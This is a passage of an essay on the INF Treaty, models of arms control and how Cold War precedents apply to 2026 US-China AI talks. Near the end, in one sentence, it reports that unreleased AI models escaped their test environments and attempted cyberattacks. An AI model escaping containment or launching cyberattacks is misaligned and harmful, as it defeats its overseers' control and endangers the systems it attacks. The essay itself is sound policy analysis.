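Another weakness of Politburo records is that the arguments in them may not be the real reasons for a decision, which may have been made before the meeting. The Soviet Politburo's notes of its meeting after Reykjavik, *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986), begin with Gorbachev telling members that a draft resolution was already in front of them. Senior members had probably also made the February 1987 decision before that month's session began.

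### Trust between Reagan and Gorbachev

In *The INF Treaty in Perspective*, Greiner believes that the missiles would never have left Europe if Reagan and Gorbachev had not come to trust each other. During the Cold War, he writes, new weapons increased distrust, which was then used to justify more weapons. Strategists on both sides planned for the worst case, and some treated a one percent chance of danger as a certainty. No offer could have satisfied people who reasoned this way, so disarmament was possible only under leaders who reasoned differently.

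If this account is right, Gorbachev should have spoken well of Reagan in private before making his concessions, and each should have accepted some of the other's promises without checking them. At Reykjavik the Soviet adviser Georgy Arbatov told Nitze that the American position would require "an exceptional level of trust" and that Moscow therefore could not accept it. Two days after the summit, Gorbachev told the Politburo that Reagan had shown "a caveman outlook", although he also called the meeting a breakthrough. In October 1987 he complained to Shultz that the Americans were trying to squeeze as much as possible out of the Soviet side. He gave his warmest report on Reagan on 17 December, after the signing, and left out a passage in which Chernyaev had mentioned Reagan's "incompetence".

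The unusually strict inspections also suggest that trust was limited. But at their first summit, in Geneva in November 1985, Gorbachev came to believe that Reagan sincerely wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons, and this encouraged him to make bold proposals. Savranskaya and Blanton add that the summits helped calm Gorbachev's fear that SDI was meant for a surprise attack. Jack Matlock, by then the American ambassador in Moscow, saw the Soviet offer on inspections as a symbol of new trust. Most of the general goodwill seems to have come after the concessions.

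### Protest and the choice of zero

The peace movements failed to stop the deployment, but they may have influenced the treaty's terms. The zero option came from European Social Democrats, and NATO governments may have adopted it to satisfy their voters and later found it hard to abandon.

If that is right, the archives should show governments citing public opinion in private to defend zero, even when their defense experts preferred to keep some missiles. Several governments did this. In 1983 a US Defense Department paper warned that European opponents of the missiles would lose interest in the talks if Washington abandoned zero. By 1986, West Germany's defense minister privately hoped an agreement would leave some Western missiles in place, and Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, had doubts about removing those missiles from Europe while SS-20s remained in Asia. But that December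 the West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, told his NATO colleagues that the alliance "must not speak with two tongues" about zero, because public support for defense depended on it.

Public opinion mattered in Moscow too. Yakovlev and Shevardnadze argued for untying the package partly to repair European trust after the new nuclear tests. This does not show that protest brought about the treaty, and Soviet hopes that protest would block the missiles may even have delayed a compromise. Protest most clearly influenced the choice of a complete ban over equal ceilings, and the ban made the treaty much easier to verify.

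### The same offer under Andropov, or without the missiles

Andropov never accepted Reagan's zero option, and his government also rejected Reagan's March 1983 offer of an equal ceiling of anywhere from 50 to 450 warheads on each side. But both offers would have required him to trade existing missiles for planned ones, and he died less than three months after the Pershing IIs arrived.

Chernenko's year in office is a better test of whether deployment led to the treaty. With American missiles already in West Germany, he returned to the talks but did not agree to eliminate both sides' intermediate-range missiles. Gorbachev did not agree to a deal on these missiles alone until he had been in power for almost two years. Deployment may have been enough to restart negotiations, but it did not produce this treaty within three years.

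It is harder to say what Gorbachev would have done if NATO had never deployed its missiles. He gave up the Oka although the United States had no similar new missile in Europe, only a threat to build one. In December 1988 he announced large cuts in Soviet conventional forces without waiting for the West to do the same. So he might have reduced the SS-20s anyway. But he would have had nothing to show his generals in return, and they were already calling one of his concessions a crime. A unilateral reduction would probably have been smaller and on Soviet terms, without a treaty or inspectors.

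Leaders' archives cannot settle why the treaty was signed, because they record only the choices leaders made in the situation they faced. But the minutes make it hard to believe that whoever led the Soviet Union in 1987 would have signed, or that the Pershing IIs made no difference to Gorbachev. Most likely, NATO's missiles gave him something worth trading for, and his own views led him to accept such an unequal trade. NATO could not have planned for those views in 1979, but its hedge kept an offer open until a Soviet leader wanted to take it.

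### How long the gains lasted

The treaty had no end date, but its inspections stopped on 31 May 2001, thirteen years after it took effect. Gruner, a retired American intelligence officer, points out that analysts then had to rely on national technical means, such as satellites, to judge whether Russia was complying. Satellites had easily found the huge Krasnoyarsk radar, but a cruise missile on a truck is much smaller, and its range is not visible from above.

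The treaty also remained in force after the Soviet Union dissolved. According to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, the United States recognized twelve former Soviet republics as successors, but only four took an active part. Russia, the most important, inherited limits that Gorbachev had accepted for the sake of a partnership with Washington that did not last. China never joined the treaty and built many missiles in the banned range, and officials in both Moscow and Washington complained about this.

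In 2017 Russia began to deploy a ground-launched cruise missile, known in the West as the SSC-8, that the United States judged to violate the treaty. Russia denied that the missile could fly more than 500 kilometers. The Trump administration gave six months' notice on 2 February 2019 and left the treaty on 2 August. doc.surf's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* dates Russia's withdrawal to 4 August 2025.

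The treaty thus kept such missiles out of Europe for roughly a quarter of a century after the last ones were destroyed. That ended once Russia no longer wanted the treaty and inspectors could no longer visit its bases. By then the United States had lost the advantage the Pershing II gave it in 1987. Because the treaty had barred the United States from producing or flight-testing replacements, it had no comparable missile ready to send to Europe when it withdrew.

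## What comparisons of treaties and formal models say about agreements between rivals

The INF Treaty is a single case, and its causes may never recur together. Chris McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026, proposed a rule that would cover all the main nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow. McGuire argues that every bilateral agreement on strategic arms came either when the two countries were already at overall parity or after one of them had concluded that it could not win and would do better to lock in a disadvantage. McGuire adds that no leading state has given up its overall advantage by signing such an agreement, and that no trailing state has accepted limits on a critical technology while it still hoped to catch up. If that is right, a country that is ahead should expect no deal until its rival draws level or gives up hope of catching up.

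### Testing the parity claim

McGuire lists eight agreements, from the 1963 test ban to New START in 2010. The table compares five of them with the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the battleships of five powers. The treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States.

| Agreement | Who was ahead | Terms | Fit with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
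| Naval treaty, 1922 | Britain and the United States | Unequal limits | Only if Japan thought it could not win |
| Test ban, 1963 | United States overall, Soviet Union in very large bombs | Same ban for both | Doubtful |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | United States in technology, Soviet Union in deployment | Equal limits | Yes, if the two leads cancel out |
| Interim Agreement, 1972 | Soviet Union in launchers, United States in warheads | Unequal freeze on launchers | Yes, if the two leads cancel out |
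| SALT II, 1979 | Neither, roughly | Equal limits | Yes |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Soviet Union in the banned missiles, United States in technology and wealth | None for either side | Yes, if Moscow thought it could not win |

The 1963 test ban is the hardest case for McGuire. Cameron writes that the United States had significant nuclear superiority in the early 1960s. Kennedy told the West German chancellor in November 1962 that superior forces had let the United States prevail over Cuba, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate that the ban could widen the American lead. The Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade rapidly expanding its missile force, so a trailing state apparently accepted limits while it still meant to catch up.

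McGuire could reply that both countries had already collected extensive test data, and that Kennedy knew a first strike could not save the United States from terrible retaliation. If parity means that each side can devastate the other, the test ban fits McGuire's account. But by that definition the superpowers were also at parity in 1987, when McGuire argues that the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty because it was losing.

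McGuire also changes the meaning of "parity" elsewhere in the argument, and choosing the measure after seeing the treaty can make almost any agreement fit. For 1972, McGuire sets an American lead in warheads against a Soviet lead in launchers and calls the result balanced, without explaining how much each lead was worth. For 1987, the measure is money and technology, although the Soviet economy had also been much smaller than the American one in 1972. START, signed months before the Soviet Union dissolved, counts as a treaty between equals because its limits were equal.

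The other half of the rule is just as flexible. Britain had long had the largest navy when it accepted equality with the United States in 1922. This looks like a leader giving up its lead, but Britain may also have concluded that it would lose a building race. Choosing between these readings requires separate evidence of what the government believed. Such evidence exists for 1987, because Gorbachev told the Politburo that another arms race would be beyond Soviet strength.

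*Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) disputes the idea that rivals need rough parity to reach an agreement. It points to the Treaty of Versailles, which disarmed Germany after the First World War, and to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Versailles is weak evidence against McGuire's rule because Germany had just lost a war. The Iran deal is more interesting because Iran accepted limits in exchange for sanctions relief. McGuire could reasonably exclude this case, since Iran was not in an arms race with the United States, but it shows that a stronger state can secure restraint by offering something other than limits on its own weapons.

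Part of the claim holds. In none of these cases did the side that was ahead knowingly give up an advantage that it considered both decisive and possible to keep. Inequality can also cause trouble after a treaty is signed, because, as Perkovich's *No Losers* warns, a shift in the military balance gives the disadvantaged side an interest in cheating or withdrawing. The book suggests that Russia may have seen itself as disadvantaged under the INF Treaty.

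Equal limits do not guarantee an agreement either. New START set equal limits on American and Russian long-range forces, but it expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes this partly to the war in Ukraine and partly to American worries about China's nuclear buildup.

### When inspection reveals too much

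In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals rarely agree to the settlement that an arms race would eventually produce, which would save them the cost of the race. Fear of cheating does not fully explain this, because a state can prove its compliance by allowing inspections. They argue that inspectors may also learn things that would help their own country in a war or an arms race.

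They set this out in a model with two states, one that might arm and one that watches it. Each round has four steps:

1. The watching state offers a settlement of their dispute, or takes a costly action such as attacking or building up its own forces.
2. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer.
3. If it accepts, it secretly decides whether to invest in new arms. The investment may or may not succeed.
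4. If the investment succeeds, everyone learns of it. If it fails, the watching state may still detect the attempt, and inspectors improve its chances.

Without a deal, the state that can arm keeps inspectors out and arms. Under a deal, the watching state offers better terms for as long as it sees no cheating. Leaving out the model's discount for future rewards, cheating does not pay if

*R*[*s* + *d*(1 − *s*)] ≥ *sG* − *c*

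Here *s* is the chance that a secret investment succeeds in a given round, *d* is the chance of detecting an investment that has not succeeded, and *c* is the cost of the investment. *G* is how much better off the cheater is when armed than when caught and punished. *R* is the value the deal saves, and so the most the watching state can offer as a reward. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the expected profit from cheating. Solving for *d* gives *L*, the lowest chance of detection that deters cheating.

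Inspections must also be safe for the state that admits them. Let *X* be what the inspecting state could get by using what it learns to attack or outbuild the other, *Y* what the inspected state could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly, and *T* the total value the two can share by keeping the peace. A deal requires *X* + *Y* ≤ *T*, because otherwise no division of *T* would satisfy both. More intrusive inspection raises *X*, so there is a highest safe level of detection, *H*.

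A deal with inspectors is therefore possible only if *L* ≤ *H*, meaning that the least inspection that would deter cheating must not exceed the most that the inspected state can safely allow. If satellites and spies already provide a detection chance of *L*, the two states can make a deal without inspectors.

Suppose that *R* is 10, *G* is 50, *c* is 1 and *s* is 0.1. Cheating is not worthwhile if 1 + 9*d* is at least 4, so *L* is about 33 percent. If inspections are safe up to a detection chance of 50 percent, a deal is possible. If a secret program is twice as likely to succeed in each round and nothing else changes, *L* rises to almost 88 percent and the deal becomes impossible.

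Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This is because the watching state would learn of any cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal.

### Iraq, battleships and missile factories

Their first case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programs by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden those programs also protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials mistakenly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, much as the critics had misread Khrushchev's refusal of inspectors as proof of bad faith.

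Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so the 1922 treaty needed no inspectors. Factories could switch from making civilian aircraft to making bombers, which made limits on air forces much harder to check from outside. Britain refused the necessary inspections because they would have exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

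For the Cold War, Coe and Vaynman compare failed talks with later successes. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles and bombers, but Moscow rejected the inspections, which American officials also privately disliked. By 1972 satellites could count launchers, and the superpowers froze those instead. This is good evidence for the model, but it supports McGuire equally well. The 1964 freeze would also have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote to their appendix.

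The INF negotiations separate the two explanations somewhat better. Washington first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in America. Instead, American engineers designed an X-ray device for the gate of the Votkinsk plant. It could distinguish a banned SS-20 from a permitted missile by the size of the second stage, without revealing the rest of the missile's design. In the model's terms, the device raised the chance of detection while giving inspectors little more to exploit.

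Coe and Vaynman's account fits the Soviet side less well. In August 1986 Akhromeyev objected that inspections of conventional forces would let Westerners "see all that shame", meaning the disorganization of Soviet divisions in Europe. Coe and Vaynman treat this as a threat to the generals' reputations, not to the country. Yet they count Khrushchev's wish to hide weakness as a security concern. The difference may have been that Gorbachev no longer expected an American attack. If so, the danger of inspection depended on what each government believed about the other as well as on what inspectors would see.

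The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so they are important cases. But the problem with inspections did not necessarily cause that spending.

### Treaties that protected the superpowers' position

McGuire, like Coe and Vaynman, looks mainly at what two rivals can do to each other. Cameron argues that in the 1960s and 1970s the superpowers also used arms control to contain wider challenges to their dominance. This would explain why the treaties left so much of the race in accuracy and warheads unrestricted. Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1985 that this was odd if their purpose was to make nuclear deterrence stable.

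One challenge was that Moscow feared a West German bomb. U.S. Secretary of State Dean Rusk thought the Soviets might go to war to prevent one. The 1963 test ban made it much harder for any country that signed without nuclear weapons to develop them. Cameron, following the historian Marc Trachtenberg, describes an unwritten bargain behind the treaty, in which West Germany would stay non-nuclear and the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone.

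The spread of nuclear weapons to other countries was a second challenge. McNamara estimated that as many as seven countries besides West Germany might soon build them, and in October 1964 China tested its first bomb. Two years later, the superpowers made concessions to each other in Europe to clear the way for the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Washington dropped a plan for a NATO fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several countries, and Moscow stopped demanding an explicit ban on training allied forces to deliver American nuclear weapons. These concessions are the best evidence for Cameron's account because, to restrain third countries, each government gave up something it had wanted.

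By the late 1960s both governments also faced restless allies. Nixon had made little diplomatic progress on Vietnam or China by the end of 1970, so the White House sped up the missile talks to give a war-weary public a success.

Cameron's explanation can also be made to fit almost any treaty, since great powers rarely sign one that would cost them their power. It also leaves room for them to have had several purposes. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that the ABM Treaty served disarmament, stability and American advantage at once, which helped it win support from people who disagreed about what arms control was for. A Quincy Institute brief uses reasoning like Cameron's to argue that nuclear cooperation today would serve the interests of the United States, Russia and China.

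### A leader and a close follower

McGuire's rule is the most pessimistic for a leader with a rival close behind. The leader will not give up its advantage, and the follower will not agree to stay second while it still has a chance of taking the lead. The two can reach an agreement only when the gap closes or the follower gives up hope of taking the lead.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a gap between leader and follower does not rule out a deal, because the leader can compensate the follower with a better settlement. But a close race may make inspection harder. If a short secret effort could put the follower ahead, cheating is tempting and the deal needs a high chance of detection. The leader also has more technical secrets to lose. In 1951, when the United States was ahead in atomic weapons, the CIA judged that detailed inspection of atomic research would let the Soviet Union "gain heavily",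 although Americans would learn more about general conditions in a closed society. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes a similar imbalance in AI, where a follower might welcome monitoring that a leader expecting a lasting monopoly would refuse.

Cameron's history suggests that a leader and a follower can reach an agreement while still competing if both fear the same outside danger. The agreement would probably restrict third parties more than the two rivals. The 1963 and 1968 treaties both seem to fit this pattern, and neither stopped the superpowers from building more weapons.

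The test ban is the most useful case for comparing the three views, because the United States was ahead and the Soviet Union had not given up. McGuire's rule fits the ban only if parity is defined loosely. Coe and Vaynman can explain it by each side's ability to detect the banned tests from outside, and Cameron by a shared fear of a West German bomb. For a country that is ahead today, the case makes a narrow agreement on something easy to observe more plausible than McGuire's rule implies. It gives much less reason to expect the country that is behind to accept a limit that would keep it there.

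### What eight treaties and a model can establish

Like the Cold War hedges, McGuire's eight agreements are not independent tests. The two sides also signed all eight, so to learn whether parity helps, a researcher would have to measure it in failed negotiations as well.

The lack of a precedent is weak evidence when there have been few chances to set one. If a leader and a hopeful follower had a one-in-four chance of agreeing each time they tried, and such pairs had tried three times, there would still be a 42 percent chance that all three attempts had failed.

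Other things changed along with the balance of power. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* stresses that Cold War negotiators feared catastrophe if they failed, and that no comparable fear has since led Washington, Beijing and Moscow to accept limits. The 1963 treaty came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, so fear may explain its timing better than the number of weapons on each side.

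Coe and Vaynman's model proves that a deal does not logically require parity, but only under the model's assumptions. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) criticizes earlier models for leaving out real choices, the option of using the weapons, or the gradual accumulation of arms. Coe and Vaynman include choices and conflict, but in their model a state either becomes newly armed or does not, so the model cannot represent a follower that closes a gap gradually. It also cannot show how much inspectors would reveal about a particular technology, which engineers and intelligence officers would have to assess.

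The model also assumes that each side knows what the other stands to gain from cheating, which removes the doubt about a rival's intentions that makes governments hedge. In *Enemies in Agreement*, which catalogues about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, Vaynman includes that doubt and argues that it can help rivals reach agreement. Governments that are sure a rival will cheat do not negotiate. A new leader or unrest in the rival country makes them less sure, so a deal with strict monitoring becomes worth the risk. Similarly, in the example at the start of this history, raising the chance that the rival is sincere from 10 to 30 percent changes the best policy from arming alone to arming while negotiating.

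Vaynman's leading example is the INF Treaty. On 10 September 1987, three months before the signing, Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel room and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Vaynman thinks such doubts probably made the treaty possible.

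## How writers on AI strategy use the Cold War precedents

President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and had AI on the agenda each time, but they have not signed an agreement to limit it. Their governments have announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, while the United States has tightened its controls on the chips that China can buy. American writers on what to do next often draw on the Cold War, usually citing Reagan, the SALT talks or nuclear deterrence, and seldom NATO's 1979 decision.

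### From Beijing to Shenzhen

At the May summit in Beijing, the Chinese and U.S. leaders endorsed "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability", in the words of Fudan University (2026). In Cold War nuclear arms control, strategic stability usually meant that neither side could gain by striking first. The two governments define the term differently, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. The summit also created a board to discuss trade in "non-sensitive goods", so AI and advanced chips were apparently left for later.

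Fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of Trump and Xi's agenda by September, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). After meeting in Washington, both governments announced an AI dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, but the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, where the Chinese text had "AI", and promised the next exchange "by November" rather than "in November". The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

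The incident channel was still mostly a plan in mid-November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue in Shenzhen would cover sharing test methods and setting up direct alerts about serious incidents, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. But two days before the leaders met there, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Press accounts of the summit do not mention a session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether one took place on schedule.

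Most recently, Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend a promise that President Joe Biden and Xi made in Lima in November 2024, which GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes as covering only nuclear weapons. It is hard to tell how firm the understanding is. Trump told NBC that the two leaders wanted "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that the Chinese foreign ministry's account does not describe any specific safety mechanism.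 Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The arming track continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centers that Chinese companies rent. Bessent called the American technological lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, and said the understanding on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". This hedge differs from NATO's because Washington has not offered to trade away the chip controls, whereas in 1979 the ministers offered to reconsider their missiles in return for Soviet limits. The U.S. trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said before the September summit that the controls were not on the agenda.

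One event that year looked more like the war scare than an arms race. In Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (roughly, "What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?", 2026), the Chinese commentator Wang Zhiyuan retells a CNN story about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. That spring, an American military analyst used a chatbot to assess the ship, and the resulting report wrongly stated that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment.

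Wang Zhiyuan points out that CNN published its story on 18 September, senior officials began eight hours of talks in New York on 20 September, and the incident channel appeared in the summit results on 26 September. Neither government has connected these events, and officials may well have planned the channel earlier. But the ship incident supports such a channel better than any missile treaty does. As with Perroots and Petrov in 1983, its outcome depended on one person's doubts about the information in front of them.

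### Leverage before a deal

Chris McGuire, in the September article for the Council on Foreign Relations, wants Washington to widen its lead first. By McGuire's estimate, American labs are six months to a year ahead, and China still believes it can overtake them. McGuire therefore argues that the United States should act to convince China that it cannot catch up, so that China prefers an early deal to a later one. McGuire supports talks about AI risks in the meantime but does not expect them to produce limits.

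McGuire has worked on both US-Russian arms control and US-China AI policy, and the facts in the article's survey of treaties are mostly right. The interpretation depends on the claim about parity, which fits the record less well than McGuire suggests. The survey's best example of a treaty that favored the stronger side is the INF Treaty. It required the Soviet Union to destroy 825 launchers and the United States to destroy 283, and it did not limit sea- and air-launched missiles, in which the United States was ahead. McGuire says Gorbachev signed it because of the cost of the arms race and American advances in missile defense and precision weapons.

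The Soviet records support the point about cost better than the point about missile defense, which worried Gorbachev less by the time he agreed to a separate missile treaty. He also hoped for a partnership with the United States, so McGuire's account might leave readers thinking that the Soviet Union signed only because it had given up hope of keeping pace.

McGuire's plan also carries a danger that the 1983 war scare illustrates. Soviet leaders at the time seem to have worried mainly about the military balance in later years, and McGuire wants Chinese leaders to become similarly pessimistic about their prospects. A government in that position may offer a deal, but it may also steal more, take more risks with safety, or consider force while it still can. The Soviet Union did none of these things on a scale that led to war, but the 1983 records are a reason to count the risk against the plan.

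Beijing may also be hard to persuade. Wang Zhiyuan cites a Stanford report in which the best American chatbot led the best Chinese one by 39 points on a scale based on users' preferences, which means that users would prefer the American model about 55 percent of the time. Wang concludes that the gap has basically closed. Users' preferences are a poor measure of the most advanced abilities, but a Chinese official who wants to believe that China can win could cite these numbers. In November, by contrast, Bessent said that China's own chip industry was "probably many years behind".

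In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China will not accept a pacing deal, which would deliberately slow frontier AI without stopping it, if the deal leaves China permanently in second place. They therefore think Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle trade unless Beijing agrees to limits that bind both countries.

Like NATO in 1979, Goldstein and Salib would make a threat that the other side can avert by negotiating. But they would threaten commerce instead of deploying weapons, and the Cold War record of economic pressure is discouraging. In the 1970s Congress made normal trade with the Soviet Union depend on freer emigration. Moscow responded in January 1975 by rejecting a trade agreement it had signed in 1972, and Jewish emigration fell that year. Carter stopped most grain sales after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Reagan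 lifted the embargo in 1981, and Soviet troops stayed until 1989.

These cases are imperfect guides because the Soviet Union traded little with the United States. China trades a great deal with it, so a threat to restrict trade would be more serious, but China could also do more damage in return. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for many advanced products. Within months the two governments were easing some of these measures. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes the United States loosening controls on some AI chips while China suspended its own controls on rare earths and critical minerals until November 2026. Trade pressure that hurts both sides can lead to a truce without any limits on AI.

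Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, would keep the bargaining much narrower. His Townhall article *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, written during the May summit, proposes a "competition floor". Above the floor, the United States would compete without restraint on chips, models and markets, and tighten its export controls. Below it, the two countries would coordinate on the use of AI as a weapon and on AI that escapes human control. Beall believes the controls have already given Washington leverage, because every Chinese official and adviser he met in Beijing complained about them.

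Beall's history is weaker than the proposal. Beall told a Chinese counterpart that the superpowers took more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 to build toward nuclear coordination. But they agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and signed the test ban that August. The first limits on missiles took almost ten years, so the remark is more accurate for arms control as a whole. The correct dates would help Beall's argument, since they show that two hostile governments can quickly reach a narrow agreement after a crisis that frightened both.

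Beall also writes that the first US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, "produced nothing because there was no leverage". But the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Six months after the Geneva talks, Biden and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions. The talks may have contributed nothing to that agreement, but a lack of leverage can't be the reason.

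Of these plans, Beall's is the least likely to frighten Beijing into a mistake, because it includes a permanent way to discuss shared dangers. But it assumes that unrestrained competition above the floor will not damage cooperation below it. The record of the 1970s partly supports this assumption, since both superpowers observed the unratified SALT II limits after relations collapsed over Afghanistan. The war scare is evidence against it, because weapons that were legal and fully announced still made warnings of attack harder to judge.

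### Deterrence, doctrine and the expectation of cheating

The most ambitious use of nuclear history is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. It proposes combining deterrence, nonproliferation (keeping dangerous AI and the chips it needs away from terrorists and other rogue actors) and competitiveness, which includes making more chips at home.

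"Superintelligence Strategy" calls its version of deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction". The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. If a country tried to gain a decisive advantage through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing data centers. Each country would know this and hold back.

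Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the plan proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, is less like Cold War deterrence than its name suggests. Mutual assured destruction relied on the threat of retaliation. It did not require either side to stop the other from building nuclear weapons, and it became dependable only after both had built thousands. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to threaten to stop a rival before it develops the dangerous capability. The United States considered doing this to China's nuclear program. In July 1963, during the test ban talks in Moscow, Kennedy told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the program or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest, and China tested its first bomb fifteen months later.

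Chinese strategists probably remember that episode, which makes it harder for the plan to reassure them. A threat of sabotage deters a government only if it believes that it will be left alone when it shows restraint. The plan also requires each side to judge correctly, possibly from thin intelligence, how close the other is to a breakthrough. American analysts disagreed for years about a few squadrons on alert in 1983. A country that wrongly concluded that its rival was weeks from decisive superiority would have a reason to attack a data center.

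Ferguson makes a broader comparison, calling for an AI doctrine like those of the nuclear age. Those doctrines took years to write and changed often. NATO's most durable one, in the Harmel Report, lasted partly because it left open how much strength was adequate and when talks should begin. A doctrine for AI might help Washington explain its policy to allies and Beijing, but it would not settle what the United States should do in a particular dispute.

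Dodge and Hochberg reject AI arms control because they expect China to cheat. The Soviet biological weapons program supports this view, but Moscow also complied with several agreements that the United States could monitor, including the INF Treaty. The Cold War cases therefore support a narrower rule against limits whose violation would be both dangerous and hard to detect. Soviet history does not show whether any limit on AI would pass that test, because that depends on the technical means of verifying it.

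### Pacing and the labs

Some of the strongest calls for restraint in 2026 came from the companies that build frontier AI. Goldstein and Salib report that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slowdown after unreleased models had escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked the US government in a July open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

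Their request resembles the work of the 1958 Geneva meeting, where scientists designed a detection network for a ban on all nuclear tests. Their governments then failed to agree on the ban. Tools for pacing may be necessary for an agreement, but the Geneva experience shows that having the tools does not ensure one.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to pace AI development at home while keeping pressure on China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposes outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause and has long supported controls on chip exports to China. This combination resembles the 1963 safeguards, which let Kennedy accept a limit while promising that the United States would not fall behind. A wait of two or three months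 is unlikely to cause the kind of decay that set in during the much longer testing moratorium.

Amodei has also used Atoms for Peace as a precedent. Eisenhower announced the program in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised to use it peacefully. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* suggested that a coalition of democracies should use AI to gain military superiority and offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported the coalition, and it compared this offer to Atoms for Peace. The program led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which still inspects nuclear sites around the world. The comparison is accurate but leaves out India's first nuclear test, in 1974, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada and the United States had supplied for peaceful purposes. AI is at least as easy to divert to other uses as nuclear technology,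 so a similar offer would need better safeguards.

### How Chinese officials and writers tell the history

Xi prefers an older precedent than the Cold War. Beall quotes opening remarks in Beijing in May in which Xi asked whether the two countries could "transcend the so-called Thucydides Trap". The phrase comes from the American political scientist Graham Allison, who argued that a rising power and an established one often end up at war, as Athens and Sparta did. Allison found 16 such rivalries over five centuries, of which 12 led to war and four, including the Cold War, did not.

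The historical precedent a writer chooses affects what each side seems to owe the other. In the Cold War model, the United States can expect to negotiate from strength with a rival that may be hostile, whereas in the Thucydides Trap the established power also has a duty to accommodate the rising one. Beall rejected Xi's wording because it implied that peace depended on easing the pressure on China.

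Xi has repeatedly asked for AI safety measures but has not publicly offered to slow Chinese AI development. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasts his appeal for safeguards at the White House in September with Trump's resistance to curbs. In Shenzhen, Xi again called for coordination to keep AI under human control. These appeals could reflect real concern, a wish to look more responsible than Washington, or an attempt to slow the United States, the leader in AI. American observers cannot tell which from his words alone, and NATO had the same difficulty with Brezhnev's offers.

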